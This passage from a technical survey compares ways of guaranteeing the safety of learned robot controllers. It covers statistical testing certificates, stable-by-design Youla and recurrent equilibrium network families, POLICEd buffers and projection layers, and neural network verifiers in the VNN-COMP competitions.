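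Fresh tests also compare well with bounds that allow for a choice among predictors. In small artificial classification problems, *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (2021) found that PAC-Bayes could compete with a loosened version of the test bound but not with the exact one. For deep networks, Picard-Weibel and colleagues observe that the best PAC-Bayes guarantees usually come from using part of the data to choose the prior. Training on that part and testing on the rest would generally have given about the same guarantee. Both results are about classifiers, but they give reason to doubt that fixing a family in advance helps much when the designer wants only an estimated failure rate and can spare the test data.

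### One controller in many tasks

The basic test measures a failure rate averaged over environments, but a warehouse owner may care more about how often the robot will fail in one warehouse over the next year. A controller that fails in 1% of all rollouts might fail 1% of the time in every warehouse, or every time in one warehouse out of a hundred.

Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, extend the fresh test to this question. They take a finished controller, trained by any method, and run m rollouts in each of n tasks drawn at random from the same source as future tasks. Each task is a complete setting with its own physics, goal and starting conditions. Let J be the controller's average score in a task, such as its success rate, and let B be the score the user requires. The certificate guarantees, with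 confidence 1 − δ, that J is at least B in a share of at least 1 − ε of new tasks.

The difficulty is that nobody observes J directly. Schnitzer and colleagues first use the m rollouts to compute a lower bound on J for each sampled task, which is wrong with probability at most β. They then count the tasks whose lower bound falls short of B. If there are k of these, ε is the solution of

Pr[Bin(n − k, 1 − β) ≥ K] − (1 − δ/(n + 1)) = Pr[Bin(n, ε) ≤ n − K]

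Bin(n, p) is the number of successes in n independent trials that each succeed with probability p. K allows for mistakes among the n − k lower bounds that reached B, because the formula requires only K of them to be correct. The first term is the chance that at least K are correct. The right-hand side is the chance of drawing at most n − K bad tasks if a share ε of all tasks is bad. Dividing δ by n + 1 lets the user try every K and keep the best result.

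In their largest experiments, Schnitzer and colleagues used 200 tasks with 1,000 rollouts each, setting β to 0.0001 and δ to 0.01. If a controller succeeded in all 200,000 rollouts, the lower bound on its success rate would be just over 99% in every task, and the formula would give an ε of about 7%. The user could then say, with 99% confidence, that the controller succeeds at least 99% of the time in at least 93% of new tasks. Extra rollouts in the same tasks would not strengthen this guarantee much. Even if the user knew every J exactly, 200 good tasks would only limit the share of bad ones to 2.3%.

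Schnitzer and colleagues ran all their experiments in four simulated environments. In a grid world, an agent crossed one of two slippery bridges. Cheetah and Walker were walking robots with bodies of varying mass and size. In Zones, a robot had to visit some coloured areas and avoid others, in an order given by a logical formula. The researchers checked the certificates against 10 million rollouts per environment. The certified levels never exceeded the measured ones and were close to them, especially where the controllers were most reliable.

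Schnitzer and colleagues also compared their certificates with those of an earlier method that first models the environment's possible transitions, and theirs were tighter with the same data. On a larger grid, the older method's bounds became much looser because it had more transitions to estimate, while the test-based certificates stayed about as close to the measured values as before. This supports the sceptic's claim that complexity does not affect a fresh test. The certificates still assume that new tasks come from the same source as the sampled ones, and the move from simulation to real robots is left for future work.

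### Testing and comparing real robots

Real robots are rarely tested for 1,000 rollouts, let alone 200,000. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual number at 20 to 30. Even a controller that succeeds in 20 out of 20 rollouts could have a failure rate of 20%.

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) reports an unusually large set of 1,800 real-world trials. A team at the Toyota Research Institute ran them to find out whether controllers pretrained on many tasks outperform those trained on one. There were 50 trials for each combination of controller, task and condition, run blind and in random order so that an operator's expectations could not favour one controller. The team aimed for tasks with success rates around 50%, where differences are easiest to see. An experiment like this can show that one controller is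 better than another even when both fail far too often for a certificate to be useful.

Comparisons need fewer trials if the experimenter can stop as soon as the answer is clear. With an ordinary test, checking the results after every trial and stopping at a favourable moment raises the chance of a false conclusion. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, avoid this with a running measure of evidence X, which starts at 1. After each pair of trials, they multiply it by

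1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀)

where r₁ and r₀ are the new and old controllers' scores, between 0 and 1, and ξ is a number between 0 and 1 set from earlier trials. If the new controller is no better on average, X does not tend to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The experimenter can therefore look after every trial and stop when X reaches, say, 20, with at most a 5% chance of wrongly declaring the new controller better. On existing robot data, this needed up to 70% fewer trials than tests with a fixed number. Scores for partial progress separated the controllers faster than a simple pass or fail.

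Ranking several controllers is harder because each pair is another opportunity for error, and seven controllers make 21 pairs. Badithela and colleagues limit the chance of any error in the ranking and direct new trials to the pairs that still need them. Their method used up to half as many hardware trials as others with the same guarantee. For seven controllers from a public benchmark, even 5,106 rollouts were not enough to order the best five at 90% confidence. Those five had average scores between 0.40 and 0.46. The benchmark's own method ranked all seven, but its order after 5,106 rollouts differed from its order after 2,450.

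Simulation can replace some real trials. In Badithela, Snyder and colleagues' *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025), the robot performs a few trials both in reality and in a matching simulation, and many more in simulation alone. The average difference between the paired results corrects the simulated average. The method needed 20–25% fewer hardware trials. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, it doesn't reduce the number of real trials if the simulated results hardly correlate with the real ones.

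### Where a test is not enough

Even with these savings, some certificates remain impractical. To show at 99% confidence that a robot fails at most once in 10,000 runs, a designer needs about 46,000 runs without a failure, or 160 days of continuous testing at five minutes per run. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) describes a way to concentrate tests on conditions where failures are likely and then correct for how rare those conditions are, but this requires control over the test conditions. Testing can also be dangerous. A controller that fails in 1% of runs will fail about ten times in 1,000 test runs, which is acceptable for a robot that handles soft parcels but not for one that lifts patients.

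Every update also needs another test. The Toyota team's results apply only to the trained networks it tested. Because training involves randomness, repeating it in the same way could produce a controller that behaves differently. After the trials, the team discovered an error in how it had normalized the pretraining data. Correcting the error would produce new controllers that the 1,800 trials did not cover. A guarantee for every parameter setting would still hold after such a correction, as long as the new controller stayed in the family and the proof did not depend on the normalization. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) develops statistical bounds for AI agents that reuse a benchmark across updates, but the calculation has to account for the reuse.

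No number of clean runs can show that failure is impossible. If a controller fails in one environment out of 10,000, 1,000 random tests have about a 90% chance of missing the problem. The 0.46% bound would still be true, but it would not be very reassuring if the dangerous environment were a shelf arrangement that one customer uses every day, or if someone could create it on purpose. A proof covers rare cases as well as common ones, provided they lie within its assumptions.

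Finally, testing only the finished controller does not protect anyone during training. A robot that learns by trial and error in the real world may run thousands of intermediate controllers, and testing each one 1,000 times would take millions of runs, many with bad controllers. In Barbara and colleagues' families, even the first untrained controller has the stability guarantee. But if the parameters change during a run, the designer also has to rule out the kind of instability that P and Q produce when they alternate.

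Testing the final controller makes more sense when that controller will stay fixed, its failures do little harm, and the designer can collect enough representative runs. Restricting the family just to estimate the failure rate would then gain little and might exclude the best controller. The case for restricting it is strongest when the restriction supports a proof and the robot must stay within a limit at all times, including during training and after updates. A hospital robot could need both approaches. Its designer might build a speed limit into every controller, then test the finished one to find out how often it drops medicine.

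## Families in which every controller has the guarantee

Clipping limits the commands of every controller in a family and requires no model of the robot. Stability and position limits also depend on how the robot responds to commands, so building them into a family requires putting some knowledge of the robot into the formula.

For stability, the best-developed formula is the Youla parameterization, which Youla and Kučera each published for linear systems in the mid-1970s. Barbara and colleagues set three requirements for their neural-network version:

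- Stable by design: every controller in the family keeps the closed loop stable over a wide range of operating conditions.
- Expressive: the family leaves out as few good controllers as possible.
- Differentiable: the controller depends smoothly on its parameters, and the parameters can take any values, so ordinary gradient-based training works.

They treat stability and differentiability as strict requirements and expressiveness as a goal.

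### Reacting only to surprises

The designer starts with a base controller that already stabilizes the robot, perhaps not very well, and an observer, which is a model of the robot that runs alongside it and predicts the next measurement. Each cycle then has five steps:

1. The robot takes a measurement y.
2. The controller subtracts the observer's prediction ŷ. Barbara and colleagues call the difference, s = y − ŷ, a surprise.
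3. The base controller computes its usual command û.
4. A learned system Q, called the Youla parameter, computes a correction ũ from the present and past surprises.
5. The motors receive u = û + ũ. The observer receives the same u and uses it for its next prediction.

If the observer predicts that a drone's altimeter will show 2.00 m and a gust pushes the drone down to 1.94 m, the surprise is −0.06 m. In still air, with a perfect model and a correct starting estimate, every surprise would be zero and only the base controller would react. Q can also receive known inputs, such as the drone's planned path.

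A small example shows why this arrangement protects stability. Suppose the robot's state is one number, which the robot measures exactly, and that

x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) + w(t)

where w is an unknown disturbance. Without control, any deviation grows by 20% per step. The base controller û = −0.7x changes the factor from 1.2 to 0.5, so deviations halve at each step.

In residual learning, the network corrects the base controller using the measurement itself. If the correction is kx, where k is the learned parameter, the factor becomes 0.5 + k. The loop is stable only if k lies between −1.5 and 0.5, so a training update that moves k to 0.6 makes the robot unstable.

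In the Youla arrangement, the correction is ks. Let the observer be

x̂(t+1) = 1.2x̂(t) + u(t) + 0.7(x(t) − x̂(t))

Subtracting this from the robot's equation gives

s(t+1) = 0.5s(t) + w(t)

The command u has cancelled out because the observer received it too. The correction therefore has no effect on later surprises, so there is no feedback through Q for training to destabilize, and the loop is stable for every value of k.

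A stable controller can still produce a large response. Under a steady disturbance of 1, the surprise settles at 2 and the state at 4k + 2. The base controller (k = 0) leaves the robot 2 units off target. Training could find k = −0.5, which removes the error, but the family also contains k = 100, which puts the robot 402 units off target. A designer who needs a particular limit on the response has to restrict k as well.

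### Contraction and Lipschitz response

Barbara and colleagues want more than stability around a single rest position, because a learned controller has to work in conditions that training did not cover. They therefore use two properties that compare any two runs. The closed loop is contracting if, for two runs a and b with different starting states but the same inputs,

|xᵃ(t) − xᵇ(t)| ≤ βαᵗ|xᵃ(0) − xᵇ(0)|

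where α is less than 1. The number β allows the runs to move apart for a while before they converge. If β is 2 and α is 0.9, the gap after 50 steps is at most about 1% of what it was at the start.

The other property is a Lipschitz bound on whole runs. Earlier Lipschitz bounds compared two readings and the two commands they produce. This one compares two sequences of inputs, such as two gusty afternoons, and the motions that result:

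‖zᵃ − zᵇ‖ ≤ γ‖dᵃ − dᵇ‖ + κ

Here z contains the robot's states and commands, d contains the inputs and disturbances, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares over all steps up to any chosen time. The term κ depends on the two starting states and is zero if they are the same. A small γ means a slight change in the wind changes the flight only slightly.

### Why the parameters must be free

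The Youla construction puts the constraint on Q instead of on the controller. In the example above, any contracting and Lipschitz Q works, but a general-purpose recurrent network (one with an internal memory) may not have these properties, and training changes its weights thousands of times. One remedy is to check a stability condition after each update and correct the weights if they violate it. Galimberti, Furieri and Ferrari-Trecate (2024) point out in *Parametrizations of All Stable Closed-loop Responses* that such constrained methods need more computation and handle large networks less well than ordinary gradient descent.

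Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, removed the need for the check. A recurrent equilibrium network (REN) has an internal state q. When it serves as Q, it computes, at each step,

z(t) = σ(D₁z(t) + C₁q(t) + D₂s(t) + b₁)

q(t+1) = Aq(t) + B₁z(t) + B₂s(t) + b₂

ũ(t) = C₂q(t) + D₃z(t) + D₄s(t) + b₃

The capital letters are matrices of weights, the b's are constants, and σ is a fixed nonlinear function such as the ReLU. The vector z holds the outputs of the network's units and appears on both sides of the first equation, so the program has to solve for it. The solution is the equilibrium the network is named after.

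Revay and colleagues show that a REN is contracting if a certain matrix H, built from its weights, is positive definite, meaning that vᵀHv is greater than zero for every nonzero vector v. Training that adjusted the weights directly could break this condition. They therefore work backwards. Training adjusts a matrix X, whose entries can be any numbers, and the program computes

H = XᵀX + cI

where c is a small positive constant and I is the identity matrix. This H is always positive definite, since vᵀHv equals |Xv|² + c|v|². The program then reads the weights off from the blocks of H.

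In the smallest possible case, a REN with one internal state and no nonlinear units, the rule is just q(t+1) = aq(t), and it is contracting if a lies between −1 and 1. The construction gives

a = 2H₂₁/(H₁₁ + H₂₂)

If X has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), then XᵀX has rows (10, 14) and (14, 20), and a is about 28/30, or 0.93. Any other four numbers also give an a between −1 and 1, because |H₂₁| is always less than √(H₁₁H₂₂), which is never greater than the average of H₁₁ and H₂₂.

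Any list of REN parameters therefore gives a stable Q, which the Youla arrangement turns into a stabilizing controller. Galimberti and colleagues developed a related family for robots that are already stable. In their simulations, mobile robots start with a controller that brings them to a target and learn to avoid obstacles and each other. The guarantee covers the stable approach to the target but not collision avoidance, which the cost function only encourages.

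RENs are flexible enough to include every stable linear system and every ordinary feedforward network as special cases. Revay and colleagues trained some with about 118,000 parameters on vibration measurements from an F-16 fighter. Barbara and colleagues name two drawbacks. Solving for z at every step can be slow in a large network, although a restricted version of the REN avoids this. The construction also makes it hard to use convolutions, the repeated local filters in many image-processing networks, so RENs do not extend easily to controllers that work from camera images.

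### Which controllers the family contains

For a linear robot, the Youla family with a contracting and Lipschitz Q consists of exactly the controllers that make the closed loop contracting and Lipschitz. A REN of a given size can represent only some of these Qs, but larger RENs can approximate any contracting and Lipschitz system.

Barbara and colleagues prove the same result for nonlinear robots whose full state the controller can measure without error. The closed loop under the base controller must already be contracting, with a Lipschitz response to disturbances and added commands. The observer predicts each state from the previous measured state, so each surprise equals the most recent disturbance. As in the linear example, the learned correction cannot affect later surprises.

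Most robots are nonlinear and measure only part of their state. Earlier researchers had proved a similar all-and-only result for these robots, but for a weaker property, finite-gain stability. This property limits the size of the robot's response according to the size of the disturbance but doesn't make different runs converge. Barbara and colleagues found a counterexample showing that the all-and-only result for contraction doesn't extend to these robots.

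### How contraction can fail

The robot in the counterexample again has a single number as its state:

x(t+1) = 0.5|x(t)| + (u(t) − η(t)) + w(t)

Here η is a known input, which can be set to zero. The robot is contracting without any control, so the base controller does nothing. The observer is a copy of the robot without the disturbance:

x̂(t+1) = 0.5|x̂(t)| + (u(t) − η(t))

The surprise is s = x − x̂, and the correction is

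u = min(2.5 − 5s, 0)

This rule has no memory and a Lipschitz constant of 5, so it is an acceptable Q. With no disturbance, runs from different starting states converge. The table shows the robot's state, calculated from these formulas, in two runs with a disturbance of 2 at every step. In run A, the robot starts at 0 and the observer at −1. In run B, the robot starts at −1 and the observer at 0.

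| Step | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | −0.50 | 2.50 |
| 2 | −2.75 | −6.75 |
| 3 | −0.38 | −8.38 |
| 4 | −2.19 | 6.19 |
| 5 | −0.97 | −1.47 |
| Long run | settles at −1.44 | cycles through 6.31, −0.92 and −9.33 |

The closed loop is not contracting, because the same robot with the same controller and the same disturbance ends up at rest in one run and oscillating in the other.

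The absolute value is responsible. Subtracting the observer's equation from the robot's gives

s(t+1) = 0.5|x(t)| − 0.5|x̂(t)| + w(t)

The command no longer appears in this equation, but it still affects the next surprise indirectly. It moves x and x̂ by the same amount, which can change the difference between their absolute values. If x is 3 and x̂ is 1, the difference is 2. If a command moves both down by 4, to −1 and −3, the difference is −2. The correction therefore affects later surprises, which affect later corrections, so Q is part of a feedback loop. Without the absolute values, the difference would be x − x̂, which the command doesn't change, and there would be no loop.

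The state nevertheless stays bounded. The absolute values of two numbers never differ by more than the numbers themselves, so

|s(t+1)| ≤ 0.5|s(t)| + 2

In both runs the surprise starts at size 1, so its size can never exceed 4. The correction therefore stays between −17.5 and 0, and the state between −31 and 31. The limit of 4 on the surprise does not depend on how strongly Q reacts.

In this example the measurement is the full state, but the observer does not use that fact. If the observer predicted from each measured state instead of from its own last estimate, every surprise after the first step would equal 2 and both runs would settle at −3.67. A designer cannot make that change if the robot measures only part of its state.

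Barbara and colleagues prove that a weaker property, which they call d-tube contraction, survives in general. For two runs with the same inputs and disturbances,

|χᵃ(t) − χᵇ(t)| ≤ καᵗ + c·max|d|

where χ is the state of the whole closed loop, including the observer and Q, κ depends on the starting states, c is a constant, and max|d| is the largest disturbance so far. If there are no disturbances, the gap shrinks to zero. Otherwise, it shrinks until the runs lie within a tube whose width is proportional to the largest disturbance. The robot still responds smoothly to known inputs. Barbara and colleagues therefore suggest estimating disturbances as accurately as possible and treating the estimated part as a known input.

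The loss matters for testing because, if a closed loop is contracting, a rollout from one starting state indicates where rollouts from other starting states will end up in the same conditions. With d-tube contraction, these rollouts could differ by the width of the tube, and one could oscillate while another comes to rest.

The designer can restore full contraction by limiting how strongly Q reacts. Suppose the path from the correction back to the surprise has a Lipschitz constant of 0.1. If Q's constant is below 10, a difference shrinks each time it goes round the loop. This is called the small-gain condition. It excludes some safe controllers because it assumes the worst case on both sides of the loop.

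### What the guarantee cost in simulation

Barbara and colleagues trained their controllers in three simulations, each with no more than four state variables. In the first, a nonlinear system with three state variables, the cost function penalised control effort, and heavily penalised commands above a soft limit. Sending no commands would have minimised the cost but made the system unstable. The trained controller cut the cost well below that of the base controller and kept the system stable, although nothing in the cost function encouraged stability.

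The second simulation used a textbook linear problem in which the best controller lies very close to unstable ones. Barbara and colleagues compared their Youla controllers with residual controllers, which used the same kind of network but fed it the measurements instead of the surprises. Over ten random seeds, the Youla controllers converged smoothly to nearly the lowest possible cost. The residual controllers never came close to that cost and often became unstable during training. Two of them, saved after 1,500 and 4,000 rounds of training, appeared stable over the 100 simulated seconds of a training run but were unstable in longer runs.

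In the third simulation, a cart had to balance a 10-metre pole whose mass could be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.35 kg, but the observer's model used 0.2 kg. When the model is wrong, the command no longer cancels out of the surprise, even in a linear system. Barbara and colleagues therefore chose a base controller that was stable over the whole range of masses and used the small-gain condition to limit Q.

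The resulting controllers stayed stable at every mass in runs up to eight times as long as those in training. Although they were not given the true mass, their cost was close to that of a standard optimal controller with fixed gains designed for it. A residual controller with an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, did well at most masses but became unstable with the lightest poles. Networks with no base controller did not reliably learn to stabilize the cart, and those that succeeded took much longer to reach a similar cost.

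The same simulation shows that a guarantee can reduce performance in a less suitable family. Barbara and colleagues also applied the small-gain condition to a residual controller. The condition had to be far stricter there because commands affect measurements much more than they affect surprises. It limited the learned part to a Lipschitz constant of 0.15, compared with 1.7 in the Youla design, and the filter in front of it was 20 times weaker. Both controllers had a stability guarantee, but the residual one performed much worse.

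The main drawback of the Youla design is that it requires a base controller, a model accurate enough for a good observer and, for the robust version, a known limit on the model's error. These requirements are realistic for a cart or a drone but much harder to meet for a robot hand that handles unfamiliar objects, because the model would have to include the objects.

### Making a forbidden region easy to check

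A stable robot can still pass through a forbidden region. *POLICEd RL* (Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr, 2024) restricts the policy family differently, so that a designer can prove that the robot stays out of such a region. The method requires a simulator or a real robot on which to try commands, but no equations for the robot's motion.

The constraint has the form Cx ≤ d, where Cx is a weighted sum of the state variables. For instance, Cx could be the height of a robot's hand and d the maximum allowed height. The buffer is the set of permitted states with Cx between d − r and d. A robot that starts below the buffer has to pass through it before it can break the constraint. The aim is to keep Cx from rising anywhere in the buffer.

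Checking this for an ordinary ReLU network would require a very large number of test points, because the network is affine (linear plus a constant) in separate pieces that can meet anywhere. Bouvier and colleagues use an existing algorithm called POLICE, which adjusts the constants in each layer so that the whole buffer falls within one piece. The controller is then affine throughout the buffer but can still take complicated forms elsewhere. The adjustment is stored in the network, so it adds no computing time when the robot runs.

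The designer then has to check only the corners of the buffer. Let ε measure how far the robot's motion in the buffer departs from an affine model. At each corner, Cx must be falling at a rate of at least 2ε. The proof takes three steps:

1. The affine model differs from the real rate of change by at most ε, so at each corner the model's Cx falls at a rate of at least ε.
2. The controller and the model are both affine in the buffer, so the model's rate at any point inside is a weighted average of its rates at the corners. It too must be a fall of at least ε.
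3. The real rate differs from the model's by at most ε, so the real Cx cannot be rising anywhere in the buffer.

Bouvier and colleagues illustrate this with a point that moves in a square of side 1 and must not move up across a line at height 0.7. The point can rise at most 0.1 in each time step, so the buffer has to be 0.1 deep to stop the point from jumping over it. The motion is exactly linear, so ε is zero. If the controller does not move the point upwards at the four corners of the buffer, it does not do so anywhere in the buffer.

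Here, membership of the family makes a controller's safety easy to check but does not guarantee it, so training still has to find a controller that passes. Bouvier and colleagues showed how much this matters with a simulated seven-jointed arm that had to reach a target just below a forbidden block. They ran each trained controller 500 times from random positions.

| Controller | Reached the target | Reached it without a violation | No violation |
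|---|---|---|---|
| POLICEd | 93.4% | 93.4% | 100% |
| POLICEd, trained without a penalty for violations | 48.0% | 41.6% | 41.6% |
| Ordinary network (TD3) | 75.8% | 12.0% | 28.4% |
| CPO | 2.0% | 2.0% | 89.9% |
| PPO-Barrier | 100% | 86.2% | 86.2% |

TD3 is a standard reinforcement learning method. CPO is the constrained training method described earlier, and PPO-Barrier learns a safety certificate along with the controller. Without the penalty, the POLICEd controller was still affine in the buffer, but nothing in training favoured an affine rule that steers away from the block. With the penalty, it was the only controller with no violations, but it failed to reach the target in 6.6% of runs, whereas PPO-Barrier always reached it. By themselves, the 500 runs without a violation would support a violation rate of at most 0.9% at 99% confidence.

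Bouvier and colleagues estimate ε from sampled movements, and if the estimate is too low, the guarantee does not hold. A higher estimate is safer but makes the corner condition harder to satisfy. They can check in advance whether a suitable affine rule exists, but not whether training will find one. Until training finds one, the robot has no protection, whereas a Youla controller is stable from the first step of training.

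The number of corners also doubles with each state variable, so a box with 10 variables, as for the arm, has 1,024 corners, and one with 30 has more than a billion. Clipping is a problem too, because it would make the controller's response non-affine inside the buffer, where the proof needs it to be affine. Bouvier and colleagues instead used a penalty to discourage excessive commands. This gives up the simplest guarantee by construction, that commands stay within their limits, for a more useful one.

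### Allowing for inertia

The corner condition can work only if a command immediately affects the rate of change of Cx. For a position limit, this is true if the commands set speeds. If they set forces or accelerations, a robot moving towards the limit will keep moving towards it for a while whatever the controller does.

Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr (2024), in *Learning to Provably Satisfy High Relative Degree Constraints for Black-Box Systems*, extend the buffer to cover speed as well as position. If y is the position and y_max the limit, the buffer contains only states in which the speed towards the limit satisfies

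ẏ ≤ β(y_max − y)

For example, let β be 0.5 per second. The robot may then approach at 0.5 m/s when it is 1 m from the limit, at 0.25 m/s when it is half a metre away, and not at all when it reaches it. To keep within this bound, the controller must make the acceleration satisfy

ÿ ≤ −βẏ

As before, the controller is affine in the buffer, and the designer checks a slightly stricter version of this condition at the corners. The guarantee covers only runs that enter the buffer slowly enough, and only while the other state variables stay within the buffer's limits. It also holds only if the robot's motion involves no randomness. Bouvier and colleagues tested the method on a simulated pendulum and a simulated space shuttle landing.

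The straight-line speed limit makes the robot slower than necessary. In the example, the robot never has to brake harder than 0.25 m/s². Braking steadily at that rate, it could stop from 0.71 m/s within 1 m, but the rule allows only 0.5 m/s. The rule also makes the robot approach the position limit ever more slowly without quite reaching it, which is a nuisance if the work is right next to that limit.

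### Correcting the command in the last layer

A designer who has equations for the robot's motion can leave the network unrestricted and add a last layer that replaces any unsafe command with the nearest safe one. This is called projection. The family then consists of every network followed by that layer. If the safe commands are those with a·u ≤ b, for some vector a and number b, the layer computes

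u_safe = u − max(0, a·u − b)·a/|a|²

A command that already satisfies the condition passes through unchanged. With several conditions, the layer usually has to solve a small optimization problem at every step.

The condition itself often comes from a barrier function h, which is positive at safe states and zero at the edge of the safe set. The layer allows h to fall no faster than in proportion to its own value:

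dh/dt ≥ −λh

Suppose a robot moves at the commanded velocity and a wall is a distance h ahead. The condition limits the forward speed to λh, the same straight-line limit as before. If λ is 1 per second and the wall is 0.5 m away, a command of 0.8 m/s forward and 0.3 m/s sideways has its forward speed reduced to 0.5 m/s and its sideways speed left unchanged. The robot approaches the wall more slowly but can still move along it.

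Every parameter setting has this guarantee by construction, including the random one before training, provided that a safe command is always available. Bouvier and colleagues note that layers of this kind need a precise model of the robot, because the layer has to work out in advance which commands are safe. If the obstacle is a person who may walk towards the robot at 0.5 m/s, the correct forward limit is h − 0.5, so the robot has to back away when the person is within half a metre. A layer that assumes a fixed wall would let it continue forward.

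Learning the barrier function from data avoids the need for equations, but the guarantee is then only as good as the learned approximation. PPO-Barrier, which learns its barrier function, broke the constraint in 13.8% of its runs with the arm.

Projection can also slow training. In front of the wall, forward commands of 0.8 m/s and 2 m/s both become 0.5 m/s. A small change to either has no effect on what the robot does, so the gradient doesn't show which way to adjust the forward command. Solving an optimization problem at every step also takes computing time, both in training and on the robot. A trained POLICEd network avoids this extra computation because it runs like any other network.

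The motors may also be unable to deliver the nearest safe command. Backup controllers are one solution, as in Gacsi and colleagues' brake design (2025) and the 2026 work on multiple backup barrier functions. They keep the guarantee by confining the robot to states from which a known backup manoeuvre works, but this may exclude states that a better manoeuvre could have handled.

A Youla controller may lose its stability guarantee when a last layer is added to limit its commands, even if the observer receives the corrected command, which it needs for its predictions to be right. In the first example, x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t), suppose the command is limited to between −1 and 1. From x = 6, the strongest allowed command gives 7.2 − 1 = 6.2, and the state keeps growing. No controller that respects the limit can bring the robot back from there, so no family can combine that limit with stability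 from every starting state. The designer can still prove stability for starting states between −5 and 5, but has to do so for the controller with its last layer in place.

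## Proving a bound for one controller chosen from the family

Many policy families do not guarantee the property a designer needs, but the designer can still train one controller from such a family, freeze its parameters and try to prove the property for that controller alone. A program called a verifier carries out most of the proof. The choice of family affects how long the verifier takes and whether it succeeds.

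### Bounding the output of a network

The simplest proofs concern the network without the robot. Suppose two proximity sensors face a wall, with readings x₁ and x₂ that run from 0 (nothing near) to 1 (almost touching). A network with two ReLU units computes the robot's speed towards the wall:

u = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

The designer wants to prove that u is never positive. Trying out pairs of readings cannot settle this, because there are infinitely many.

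Interval arithmetic computes a range for each quantity from the ranges of its inputs. Here x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the first ReLU gives a number between 0 and 1. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, and the second ReLU leaves it unchanged. Therefore u is at most 1 − 0 = 1. This bound is correct but too loose to be useful. For u to equal 1, x₁ would have to be 1 in the first unit and 0 in the second, which is impossible because both units receive the same readings. Interval arithmetic does not account for this dependence.

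Linear bound propagation keeps part of this information by bounding each unit with a linear function of the readings instead of a fixed number. If z lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never more than (z + 1)/2. The second unit's input is never negative, so its output is exactly x₁ + x₂. Together these give

u ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 − (x₁ + x₂) = 0.5 − 0.5x₁ − 1.5x₂

which is at most 0.5. The bound has halved, but it still allows the robot to move towards the wall.

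The remaining error comes from the first unit, whose input can have either sign. The verifier can treat the two signs separately:

- If x₁ ≥ x₂, then u = (x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂) = −2x₂.
- If x₁ < x₂, then u = 0 − (x₁ + x₂) = −(x₁ + x₂).

Neither expression can be positive, so u is at most 0 for all readings. This method is called branch and bound. The verifier computes a bound and, if it is too loose, splits the problem into smaller ones and bounds each. It can split on the sign of a unit's input, as here, or divide the range of a reading.

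Most verifiers also search for a counterexample, an input that breaks the property. Manganaris and colleagues call this search falsification. Finding a counterexample shows that the property doesn't hold, but the property isn't proven just because the search fails to find one.

A verifier is sound if it never reports a proof of a false property. It is complete if, given enough time, it always reaches a definite answer. Interval arithmetic by itself is sound but incomplete, since in the example it could not determine whether u can be positive. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes a verifier called PyRAT, which its developers describe as complete for ReLU networks. Completeness is possible for these networks because they have finitely many units. Once the verifier fixes the sign of every unit's input,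 the network is linear and the verifier can compute its exact maximum.

The number of cases makes this difficult. If 50 units can each have an input of either sign, there may be 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about a million billion. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 edition of the same competition, which includes a set of problems that show why a general shortcut is unlikely. Each network in the set encodes a 3-SAT logic puzzle, which is a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C". The network has an input that breaks the stated property exactly when some choice of true and false satisfies every condition. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, and no known method can do that in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the puzzle.

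This applies to the worst case. Four verifiers solved all 100 of the competition's puzzles, which had up to 100 variables. Networks trained for practical tasks can also be much easier to verify than their size suggests, because the inputs of most units may keep the same sign throughout the range the verifier checks.

### How large a network verifiers can handle

Thirteen tools took part in VNN-COMP 2026. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation with branch-and-bound and runs on graphics processors. The table gives its results on five of the benchmarks.

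| Network | Parameters | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Suitable turn advice over ranges of flight conditions | 139 proved, 47 disproved |
| Aircraft taxiing from generated images | 203,000 | Output stays close to a linear approximation | 59 proved, 1 disproved |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same label after slight changes to an image | 123 proved, 77 undecided |
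| Indoor object recognition (MetaRoom) | 466,000–7.4 million | Same label after a slight camera movement | 93 proved, 6 disproved, 1 undecided |
| Image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | Same label after changes to one or more pixels | 18 proved |

Verifiers have become faster on the collision-avoidance networks. They originally took between seconds and days per problem and did not finish some. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

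The number of parameters in a network is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the largest transformer in the competition, but α,β-CROWN proved every property of VGG-16 and only slightly more than 60% of the transformers' properties. Transformers contain more kinds of nonlinear operation, which are harder to enclose between linear functions. VLA models are also built from transformers and are tens of thousands of times larger than those in the competition.

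A proof's usefulness also depends on the range of inputs it covers. In the MetaRoom problems, the camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre. A robot's camera can easily move further than that between two frames, so a proof over that range covers very little of what the robot will see.

The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems in the competition. The organisers note that the benchmark's designers had removed most cases with known counterexamples, which makes the benchmark a weak test of whether a reported proof is correct. ACT also received penalties for ten answers on other benchmarks, so its perfect score needs independent confirmation.

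Verifiers can have bugs. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, and a newcomer called Agate gave 955, which its developer attributes partly to a late bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, gave none, although its developers had produced it in two months with an AI coding tool. Rounding can also cause errors because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, which the robot's computer does not use. Ladner and colleagues eventually want to require proofs that a separate program can check. Until then, a designer can at least check the same property with two independently written verifiers.

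### From the network to the closed loop

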